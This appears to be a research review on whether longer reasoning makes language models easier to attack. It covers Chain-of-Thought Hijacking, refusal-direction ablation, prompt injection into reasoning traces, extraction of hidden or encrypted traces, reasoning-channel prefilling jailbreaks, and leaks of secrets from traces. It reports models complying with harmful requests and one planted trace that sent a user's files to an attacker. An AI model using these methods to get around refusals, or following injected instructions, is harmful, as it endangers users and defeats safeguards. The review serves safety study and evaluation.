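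Most experiments measure only the amplification, so they don't show how serious the threat is. A better test would use a working application with its own search system, normal limits and a realistic mix of questions. Researchers would plant decoys on a few of the pages it could find, then record how often the application retrieved one, how often the model then worked on it, how much money and delay this added across all queries, and what the attack cost to mount. Developers could reasonably ignore an attack that took a week of planting pages and added $31 to a monthly bill, but not one that altered a single file and tripled the cost of every task a company's coding agents performed.

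## Does the length of the reasoning itself weaken refusal?

A slowdown attack succeeds once the model reasons for too long. Zhao and colleagues think that in Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, a jailbreak that puts a long puzzle before a harmful request, the long reasoning also dilutes the internal signal that makes a model refuse. They have good evidence that this signal weakens in an open-weight model as puzzle reasoning gets longer, but not that this weakening makes the attack work. In other studies, more reasoning sometimes made models more compliant, sometimes made them refuse more, and sometimes changed little.

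### The pilot study

Zhao and colleagues first tested s1-32B on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, varying how much the model reasoned. It complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning.

The rise from 51% to 80% is hard to interpret because the prompt changed as well as the reasoning trace. A prompt that asks a model to work through a request in detail may also push it towards answering. The rise from 27% to 51% doesn't have this problem, but it comes from comparing almost no reasoning with some, so it doesn't show whether long reasoning weakens refusal more than short reasoning does.

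Because the pilot used no puzzles, the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request itself. The pilot therefore supports refusal dilution only indirectly, since that hypothesis is about harmless reasoning.

### Measuring refusal inside the model

To test the hypothesis more directly, Zhao and colleagues needed to measure refusal before the model answered. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They worked with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 40 layers. They averaged its activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues had used the same method on ordinary chat models in 2024.

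The refusal component measures how far an activation points in that direction:

R = ⟨h, v⟩

Here h is the activation at the last token the model has read, and v is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. The brackets mean that we multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the products. If activations had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 5) would have a refusal component of 7, and one of (1, 1) would have 1.4.

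The direction comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so it might only track whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether it also controls refusal. Removing the direction from the model's activations raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 11% to 91%. Adding it on harmless requests lowered compliance from 94% to 1%.

These large effects show that changing this one direction can switch refusal on or off in Qwen3-14B. However, removing the refusal component completely is far more drastic than weakening it, so the test doesn't show how far the component has to fall before the model starts to comply.

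### What happens over 47,000 tokens

The researchers then measured the refusal component after different amounts of puzzle reasoning. They took a 47,000-token puzzle-solving trace produced by Qwen3-14B and cut text from the middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. Each test text consisted of the puzzle, an instruction and one version of the trace. The instruction was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful and wrapped in a well-known jailbreak template.

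The refusal component fell for both kinds of harmful instruction as the trace got longer, mostly in the later layers. It barely changed for harmless instructions. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern more weakly over a shorter range of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

This is the best evidence for refusal dilution, because the prompt stayed the same while the length of the reasoning varied. But the measurement came at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had turned to the instruction. In its original run, the model reasoned separately about the instruction after solving the puzzle. That second stage gives it another chance to recognize the harm, and the refusal component might recover there.

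The researchers also recorded only the internal signal in this test, not how often the model refused when it continued from each version of the trace. They didn't try replacing the trace with other text of the same length, so the fall in the signal might come from any long text between the request and the answer, whether or not the model wrote it as reasoning.

### Where the attention goes

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which separately compute how much weight to give each earlier token. Zhao and colleagues added up the last token's attention to the harmful request and divided it by its attention to the puzzle's wording in the prompt. This ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace. This range of trace lengths is narrow compared with the 47,000 tokens in the other test.

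The fall in the ratio also suggests distraction more than the dilution in the name, although both could happen at once. If a longer trace simply took attention away from everything before it, the request and the puzzle would lose attention in the same proportion, and the ratio would stay the same. Its fall means that the model shifted its attention from the request towards the puzzle.

Finally, the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible by selecting the 60 whose relative attention to the harmful request fell most consistently as the trace grew. In the published comparisons, disabling six of these heads reduced the refusal component more than disabling six random ones, and disabling heads in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than disabling those in deeper layers.

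Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack undermines a specific group of safety-critical attention heads, but their experiment shows only that those heads help maintain the refusal signal. To show that length causes the jailbreak through its effect on those heads, researchers would have to take a long trace on which the model complies, restore the heads' attention to the request, and see whether the model refuses again.

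### What happens to the answers

The researchers' own test on GPT-5-mini fits their explanation poorly. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With only 50 requests, these differences may be due to chance. But if the attack worked because of long hidden reasoning, it should have succeeded much less often at minimal effort.

The hypothesis could still be right. Effort settings don't fix the amount of reasoning, so the puzzles may have drawn out some even at minimal effort. The model can also work through a puzzle in its visible answer before it gets to the harmful part, which would still put a lot of harmless text between the request and the harmful part. Counting all the tokens the model wrote before it complied would help settle this.

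Wu and colleagues found that reasoning length had almost no effect on whether models refused plain harmful requests. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 45 categories, and forced open-weight models to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests in its final answers throughout that range, and the other models' refusal rates also changed little. In the s1-32B pilot, by contrast, compliance rose steeply.

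Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, and 2,885 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each prompt, they either cut the reasoning short or prolonged it, without changing the prompt's wording.

More reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point lengthened the traces but made little further difference, which counts against the idea that length itself weakens refusal.

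Ri and colleagues argue that these models largely settle whether to refuse before they have reasoned much. A simple classifier that saw only the activation at the first reasoning token predicted the final outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also cut traces at various points and generated eight answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

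variation = 4q(1 − q),

which is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when they all agree. After only the first fifth of the trace, the average variation was already below 0.2. For comparison, a refusal rate of 5% gives 0.19.

The text of 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

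If the outcome is usually fixed that early, a long trace has little chance to gradually weaken refusal. Puzzle prompts may be an exception, because a model that spends the first fifth of its trace on a Sudoku may not yet have considered the harmful request. Ri and colleagues did not test prompts designed to draw out long, unrelated reasoning, so their result is stronger evidence against a general effect of length than against an effect of long puzzles.

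### Nerd sniping

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI noticed a problem with unusually long reasoning months before Zhao and colleagues described their attack. They grouped o1's responses by the requested level of reasoning. Within each group, they compared attack success rates between the 5% of responses with the most reasoning and those near the median. The longest responses had the higher rate at every level except the lowest. The researchers thought the model had become stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, which they called "nerd sniping".

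The nerd-sniping result and the main finding that more reasoning usually protects a model can both be true. The main finding comes from comparing the same kinds of attack at different reasoning levels, while the nerd-sniping result comes from comparing different cases at the same level. The cases that draw out the most reasoning may be the hardest ones.

An invented example shows how both can hold. Suppose that 95% of attacks are ordinary and 5% are unusually confusing.

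| | Tokens, low setting | Attack success | Tokens, high setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks (95%) | 1,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 5% |
| Confusing attacks (5%) | 5,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 30% |
| All attacks | | 21.5% | | 6.3% |

In the example, raising the setting makes the model safer against both kinds of attack. But at either setting, the longest traces have the highest attack success, because they come from the confusing attacks. This correlation doesn't show that shortening those traces would help, and in the example it would make the model less safe.

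Research on mathematical reasoning has found this kind of selection effect. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that longer traces from a small Qwen model were more often wrong. The relationship almost disappeared when the comparison was limited to pairs of traces that followed the same plan, because the longer traces were mostly attempts at harder problems.

Selection may not be the whole explanation for nerd sniping. Zaremba and colleagues also report that their automated attacker sometimes found a "distraction attack", in which the model used an abnormally large amount of reasoning. They warned that an attacker could deliberately get a model to reason about something other than its policies, which is close to what Chain-of-Thought Hijacking attempts. On their account, the danger comes more from what the model reasons about than from how long it reasons.

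### A sudden drop instead of a slow decline

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, this refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it fell sharply. The models had apparently identified the request as harmful but complied anyway.

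Under refusal dilution, the decline would be gradual instead. The two findings may still be compatible, because a model that reasons about a harmful request keeps writing text related to the harm, while a model that reasons about a puzzle does not. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so reasoning contributed to the failure. But well-aligned models, including Qwen3's thinking models, showed little or no drop.

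Yin, Leong and colleagues also found attention heads that suppress refusal. Disabling a small number of them brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models. The heads that Zhao and colleagues found have the opposite role, since disabling them weakens the refusal signal. A complete explanation would have to cover how a long puzzle affects both kinds of head.

The refusal direction may also capture only part of the mechanism. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They pushed its activations away from the refusal direction and varied what happened to the reasoning trace.

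| Activations | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Original | 39% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Removed | 70% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Written anew under the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Taken from the run above | 48% |

The original trace made it harder to get the model to comply by changing its activations, so reasoning can strengthen a refusal. But a trace written while the researchers were changing the activations caused compliance in nearly half the cases, even after they stopped. *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* reports that changing only the activations of reasoning tokens is enough to control this model's output.

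Both results suggest that the content of a reasoning trace can strongly affect whether a model refuses. They come from one small model, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the effect of length. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a single number, measured before the model has considered the request, can predict whether it will refuse.

### Disguise, distraction and long context

A puzzle prompt may produce more reasoning than a plain harmful request, but among other differences, the attacker may also have rewritten the request so that it no longer looks harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this rewriting matters in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They either stated 100 harmful requests openly or split them into fragments that the model had to combine, then hid the text in up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated material from books.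 A response counted as safe unless the judge gave it the highest score for harm.

| Average over 15 models | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated openly | 100% safe | 96% | 95% |
| Request split into fragments | 55% safe | 43% | 42% |

Splitting up the request reduced safety by 45 percentage points even without added text. Adding 64,000 tokens reduced it by another 13 points for split requests but only 5 for openly stated ones. Most models therefore continued to refuse a request they could recognize, even when it made up a tiny fraction of the text. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose safety fell to 55% on openly stated requests.

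This counts against a simple version of refusal dilution, in which harmless tokens outweigh harmful ones by number alone. It also makes disguise a strong alternative explanation for the puzzle attack, at least for the prompts in which the attacker model rewrote the request. However, the model may attend much more to text it has written while solving a problem than to text from a book.

Fu and colleagues also varied the effort setting while keeping the prompts the same. With split requests and 64,000 tokens of added text, the share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Traces from the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggest that more reasoning helped the models recognize the split requests as harmful. With 16,000 tokens of added text, the smaller model combined the fragments but failed to recognize the result as harmful in 73% of cases at low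 effort and 13% at high effort. That reasoning was about the request itself, however, and a model given a long puzzle may do less of it.

*RAPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train safer reasoning, provides evidence for this idea of distraction. On one set of attacks, 28% of the reasoning was about safety when the model refused, compared with 16% when the jailbreak succeeded. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety. The share can also fall without dilution, which happens when the puzzle takes up more of the trace, because the model may simply think less about the risk.

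Long inputs can weaken safety even without long reasoning, but their content seems to matter. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), attacks on a short-answer model succeeded more often when the input included long harmless text on the same subject as the harmful request. Random text had much less effect. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes a prompt injection that gives the model false criteria for a decision. Filler of the same length had almost no effect, but it was only a few hundred tokens long.

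Two other studies point to a larger role for length or proportion. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) inserted passages from old books between a model's safety instructions and a jailbreak. The instructions protected the model less as the passages got longer, and eventually the model did worse than one with no such instructions. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found that a model is more likely to answer a harmful question when it arrives in a batch of harmless ones. The effect was weaker when two of the questions were harmful, which is consistent with dilution. Neither result depends on a long reasoning trace, so if something similar explains the puzzle attack, short-answer models should be vulnerable to that attack too.

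Repeated revision of the prompts, rather than the length of the reasoning, could account for much of the attack's success rate of 94% or more. It could also account for the similar results at all three effort settings on GPT-5-mini, since the attacker model can adapt its prompts to each setting. It can't explain the fall in the refusal component, because that experiment involved no search for better prompts.

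### The missing experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would write a set of puzzle prompts in advance, without revising them based on the target model's responses, and vary only the length of the reasoning. For each prompt, they would give the model 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning and let it finish. A judge who didn't know the length would then score the answer. Half of the requests would be stated openly and half disguised. One control would put the same puzzle-solving text in the prompt instead of the reasoning trace. Another would replace the puzzle reasoning with equally long reasoning about whether the request is acceptable.

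| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refusal dilution | Refusals fall steadily as the puzzle reasoning gets longer, even for openly stated requests |
| Distraction | Refusals fall with long puzzle reasoning but not with equally long reasoning about the request |
| Long context | Refusals fall just as much when the text is in the prompt |
| Disguise | Rewording the request matters much more than length |
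| Repeated revision | The fixed prompts rarely succeed at any length |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would also need several hundred requests at each length, because with only 50, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues have already made reasoning traces of six lengths for a fixed prompt, so they could let Qwen3-14B continue from each one and count the refusals. That alone would show whether the fall in the refusal component changes what the model does.

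No published study up to December 2026 appears to have run the full experiment. Ri and colleagues come closest. They kept the prompts fixed, varied the length of the reasoning and examined the answers, but the reasoning was about the request rather than an unrelated puzzle. Fu and colleagues separated the effect of disguise from the effects of input length and reasoning effort, but the extra reasoning in their study was also about the request. Repeating either study with a long puzzle added to every prompt would test the case that matters most for refusal dilution.

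## Does it matter who can read the reasoning and whether it can act?

Most of the evidence that longer reasoning protects models comes from grading their final answers. But an attacker who can read the reasoning trace, or make the model act while it is still reasoning, may get what they want before the model answers. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made open models' final answers safer or left them about as safe. They also graded the traces, and there the models did worse the more they reasoned, which they call an inverse scaling law.

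### Grading the trace

R1-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, resisted about 90% of prompt injections with 100 tokens for reasoning and fewer than 20% with 16,000. Its score for protecting a secret key fell by roughly 60% over the same range. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

These scores depend on whether the trace contains unsafe or forbidden text, regardless of the final answer. That is a harsh standard for prompt injection. In one test item, the model has to explain a law against accounting fraud, but the accompanying text also contains a question about what books are mainly made of. The item lists "paper" as a sign that the model has answered the planted question. A model might write that the text contains a question about books, that the answer is paper, and that it should ignore the question. This would be a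 correct way to handle the injection, but a check for the word "paper" would count the trace as a failure. Longer traces leave more room for this kind of discussion, so part of the decline may come from models identifying the attack.

### Why longer traces contain more harmful text

Wu and colleagues explain the trend with a short probability argument. Extending a trace can't remove a harmful token that is already in it, so the chance that the trace contains at least one never falls as the trace grows. To say how fast the chance rises, they assume that each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever the model has written before it. The chance that any one token is harmless is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that all L tokens are harmless is at most (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times. Therefore

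Pr(at least one harmful token in L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

Even a tiny risk adds up. If p is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the minimum chance grows as follows.

| Tokens in the trace | Minimum chance of a harmful token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 16,000 | 80% |

The argument assumes that the risk per token never drops below p. It fails if the risk disappears once the model has recognized an attack and returned to its task. For example, if the risk is 0.0001 per token for the first 1,000 tokens and zero after that, the total risk stays at about 10% however long the model continues.

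The results for R1-Qwen-14B suggest that the risk per token falls as the reasoning gets longer. The model failed about 10% of the injection tests within 100 tokens. If the risk per token had stayed constant, it would have failed 80% by about 1,500 tokens and nearly all by 16,000. If the actual failure rate at 16,000 tokens was close to 80%, most of the risk came early, which would make sense if models tend to mention planted text soon after reading it.

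Even the claim that the chance never falls applies only when the same trace is extended, as in budget forcing. Raising the effort setting on a commercial model may change the trace from the first token. A model that starts by checking its rules could write less harmful text in 5,000 tokens than it would otherwise have written in 500, so the inverse scaling law may not hold across effort settings.

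### When a bad trace does harm

Wu and colleagues point out that unsafe text in a trace isn't always a practical danger. Someone who injects an instruction usually wants to change the model's answer, so they gain little if the model only mentions the instruction while reasoning. But if an attacker can read the trace, a secret key that appears there is exposed even if the model refuses to reveal it in the final answer. The same is true of dangerous details that the model works out before refusing a harmful request. R1-Qwen-14B's steepest decline, on prompt injection, is therefore the least worrying. Attackers can also deliberately target the trace. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.6% at getting harmful content into the reasoning without changing the answer.

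The best evidence on secrets comes from comparing the same models with reasoning on and off. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, set up simulated assistants for organizations such as a hospital and a tax office. Each assistant had the records of three invented people and a rule against revealing one person's data to another.

With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 42% of its answers, down from 55% with reasoning off. But 65% of its replies leaked data in either the answer or the trace, so reasoning increased its total exposure. Checking only the answers would have suggested that reasoning improved the model's privacy. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, another open model, rarely leaked anything in its answers but exposed records in half of its replies when the trace was included. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, reasoning raised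 leaks in the answers themselves from 69% to 79%.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar split in models that use tools. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some traces revealed sensitive conclusions that the answers did not.

Telling a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning does not work well. Otroshi Shahreza found that an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to use placeholders such as "address" instead of the real data still put at least one real item in the reasoning trace 19% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

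Showing users a summary instead of the full reasoning trace may still expose confidential information. According to *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password to unauthorized users in its answers, but often did so in its reasoning summaries.

A model can leak information even when nobody sees its reasoning. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on refused to answer in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% of cases where they didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it just answered "no". The model had looked up the record before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis.

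Otroshi Shahreza tested models without an outside filter or access control. A well-designed hospital system would not give the model other patients' records, so the model could not leak them.

### Reasoning that can call tools

Some models can search the web, run code or use other software while they reason. An instruction injected into the reasoning trace matters much more for these models, because they may carry it out before they answer. An unsafe action takes effect even if the model later corrects its reasoning and writes a good answer.

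Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 examples in which planted text was meant to trigger a particular tool. The open models had no built-in way to use tools while reasoning, so the researchers told the models they could write tool calls in the reasoning trace, then counted the unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack when its reasoning budget was 100 tokens, but only about 87% of attacks when the budget was 8,000.

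The experiment is a simulation, and the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. The perfect score at 100 tokens may mean only that the model had little room to write a tool call. Models trained to use tools learn a specific format for real calls, so they may be better at discussing an action without taking it.

The probability argument applies more directly to actions than to words, because a model can correct a bad idea later in its trace but can't take back an email it has sent. Even so, the risk keeps growing only while the model might still act on the planted text, and a model that has recognized an injection may ignore it from then on.

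### Hidden traces can leak

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning, which should protect any secrets it contains as long as it stays hidden. Wu and colleagues point to a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to get o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning. Both models revealed it at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Attackers have also tried this outside contests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in other languages. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

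A flaw in how providers stored hidden reasoning exposed far more. Providers return the trace to the customer's software as encrypted text so the model can continue from it in the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the encryption did not tie a trace to its original conversation, and they recovered the plain text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In one test, 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. The providers have since fixed the flaw.

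The researchers also decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks of reasoning from publicly posted agent logs. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys (about one credential for every 1,700 blocks). In users' own sessions, 64 of the sensitive items did not appear in the visible conversation, so the people who shared those logs could not have known to remove them. Some traces also contained hazardous details that the model had left out of a safe answer, which is the danger Wu and colleagues had described.

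Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, recovered hidden reasoning with another method, which relies on models keeping their reasoning available while they use tools. On three open models, where the researchers could check the result against the real trace, up to 66.4% of attempts produced a nearly exact copy. On five commercial models from Google and Anthropic, they could compare only the length and, for some models, a summary. In one attempt they extracted 33,463 tokens from Gemini 2.5, close to the reported count of 32,948. Similar lengths don't prove that the text is the same, but the result suggests that even very long traces are vulnerable.

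An attacker who wants to copy a model's abilities may not need its reasoning trace. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct useful reasoning from answers and summaries. The reconstructed reasoning can help train a rival model, but it is unlikely to contain a password that appeared only in the original trace.

Most of these attacks reveal reasoning from the attacker's own conversations, which can expose dangerous details, the provider's methods, and anything confidential the application's developer gave the model. Reading a stranger's reasoning is harder, and Panfilov and colleagues did it with logs people had made public. These results show that hiding a trace doesn't fully protect it, but they don't establish that longer traces are more likely to leak.

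### When an attacker can write the trace

Some developer interfaces let customers supply text that the model treats as its own earlier output. DeepSeek's has an editable field for the reasoning. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested whether attackers could use this access to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They supplied harmful reasoning, the opening words of an answer, or both. The opening was either the same for every request or written for each one.

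| Successful attacks | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| General opening and reasoning | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Specific opening and reasoning | 97% | 76% | 0% |

The harmful reasoning had no effect by itself, but combined with an opening for the answer, it raised the success rate by 14 to 46 percentage points on the two vulnerable models. Brůna and colleagues suggest that a model can still refuse after complete reasoning, whereas an unfinished sentence in the answer pushes it to continue. They did not test this explanation directly.

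The trace may also act as a safeguard, though the evidence for that is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted the openings better than Gemini. In 22% of cases with the general opening, it started to give a harmful answer and then stopped, which could mean it was able to correct itself. But the two models differ in many other ways. Only DeepSeek's interface had a real reasoning field to edit, so the researchers used imitation reasoning for the other two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash also graded all the answers, including its own, although its grades matched a researcher's in 92 of 100 cases.

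Planted reasoning can be harmful by itself. Panfilov and colleagues hid an instruction in an encrypted trace, and a model that later continued from the trace wrote a script that sent the user's files to an attacker. The user had made an ordinary request, so the model had no harmful request to refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues also found that a trace alone could make a small model comply with harmful requests, but that model had written the trace itself. Brůna and colleagues used reasoning written by another model, which may be less convincing.

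OpenAI's interfaces ignore text that a customer supplies as the start of the model's answer, and some newer Claude models reject it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted such text during the tests but almost never complied, so a model can resist this attack even when its interface doesn't block it.

### Testing a deployed product

A provider would have to test a real product as a whole, with its usual tools, filters and access controls, to find out whether longer reasoning makes it less safe. It could place fake passwords and personal records where the model would normally find real ones, then run the same attacks at several reasoning-effort settings. Outside researchers could design the attacks, but only the provider can reliably read the full reasoning traces.

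The provider would need to count four outcomes separately: unsafe final answers, secrets in text visible to the user, secrets that an outsider extracts from the hidden trace, and unsafe actions that the tools carry out. A secret that stays in the trace would count as a risk but not yet a loss. If unsafe actions or successful extractions became more common at higher effort, the inverse scaling law would matter in practice even with hidden traces. If only the number of secrets in the trace increased, the danger would depend on how well the provider kept the trace hidden.

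## Do reasoning models resist attack better or worse than short-answer models?

Secrets in a reasoning trace endanger only some applications, so a developer choosing between a reasoning model and a short-answer model mostly needs to know which one less often gives the answers or takes the actions an attacker wants. Published comparisons disagree, partly because many compare models that differ in much more than reasoning. The most informative comparisons test the same model with reasoning on and off. In those tests, open Qwen3 models were usually easier to jailbreak with reasoning on, while recent Claude models resisted prompt injection about equally well either way.

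### Comparing unrelated models

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models against up to 19 jailbreak methods. The average attack success rate was 50% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a short-answer model. The difference may not be due to reasoning, because R1 has 671 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion, and different companies trained them on different data.

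Other comparisons in the same study give different results. Vicuna-7B, a short-answer model, did as badly as R1, at 51%. Among the commercial models, o1 averaged 21% and GPT-5 28%, both better than GPT-4.1, which answers directly and averaged 36%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also answers directly, did better than all three, at 11%. Chen and colleagues think content filters around the commercial models stopped some of the attacks. If so, the figures for those models don't measure the models alone.

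A study of models that accept images has the same problem. In *GAMBIT*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a new jailbreak on 750 harmful requests, allowing five attempts at each. It succeeded on 86% to 91% of requests against four short-answer models. It succeeded on 89% to 92% against three of the four reasoning models, but on only 31% against the fourth, OpenAI's o4-mini.

Hu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning models are especially susceptible. Three of the reasoning models did about as badly as the short-answer models, and o4-mini did far better. Its advantage probably comes from its training or filters, since it also resisted all three older attacks in the study better than the other reasoning models did.

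### Comparing a model with its reasoning-trained relative

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) makes a closer comparison by pairing reasoning models with short-answer models from the same family. It covers three families and uses 35 sets of test prompts. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the short-answer ones, but some of the differences behind these averages were much larger.

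| Attack success, short-answer → reasoning | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak (TAP) | 4% → 82% | 48% → 26% | 41% → 82% |
| Odd text added after the request | 0% → 47% | 23% → 0% | 0% → 42% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 26% → 26% | 60% → 66% | 26% → 31% |
| Prompt injection | 52% → 53% | 82% → 68% | 68% → 54% |
| Requests for malware | 90% → 64% | 75% → 71% | 89% → 62% |
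| Code that attacks web pages | 37% → 0% | 50% → 1% | 13% → 10% |
| Terminal control codes | 59% → 55% | 34% → 42% | 55% → 62% |

The average depends on how many prompt sets each kind of attack has. Role-play jailbreaks have 17 of the 35, while TAP and the added text have one each. If each row of the table counted equally, the small advantage of reasoning would disappear, with averages of about 45% for the reasoning models and 44% for the short-answer ones. For DeepSeek alone, reasoning lowers the average from 39% to 35%, but with equally weighted rows it would raise the average from 38% to 47%. The results for the attacks an application is likely to face are therefore more useful to its developer than the overall average.

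The pairs are also only loosely matched. DeepSeek's two models share a base, but the short-answer Qwen model specializes in programming. In the Llama pair, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter short-answer model and NVIDIA produced the 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. NVIDIA may have given its model better safety training as well as teaching it to reason.

Young (2025) found the largest difference in favor of reasoning, in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*. In TEMPEST, an attacker model holds several conversations with the target at once, changes its approach when the target refuses, and drops conversations that aren't working. Young tested 100 harmful requests on each model. The attack succeeded on 97 against Kimi K2, a short-answer model from Moonshot AI, and on 42 against the reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking.

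The attacker also needed about 67 queries per success against Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with about 13 against Kimi K2. These figures are the total queries sent to each model divided by the number of successes.

The comparison between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking may not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training that taught Kimi K2 Thinking to reason may also have changed what it refuses. Young describes the comparison as a controlled test of turning reasoning on, with the same architecture, parameters and training data, but the study lists the two as separate models of the same size. Cogito 2.1, which the study also labels as a reasoning model, complied with 96 requests, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee resistance to TEMPEST.

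DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the responses. A second judge agreed with it on 79% of 500 sampled conversations. Errors on that scale make the exact rates uncertain but are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Researchers can turn reasoning on or off in a Qwen3 model without changing the model itself. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Fan Yang (2025) tried four older jailbreak methods on smaller Qwen3 models. None of these attacks was designed for reasoning models.

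| Attack | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak prompts | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| WildJailbreak prompts | Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| WildJailbreak prompts | Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Optimized odd text (GCG) | Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 40.2% |
| Example of a harmful answer (ICA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.6% | 55.2% |

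The last row is an exception. Yang tested four Qwen3 models with four attacks and two sets of requests, and found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in 29 of 32 comparisons. The same was true in 12 of 16 comparisons on two commercial models with a reasoning switch, Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao.

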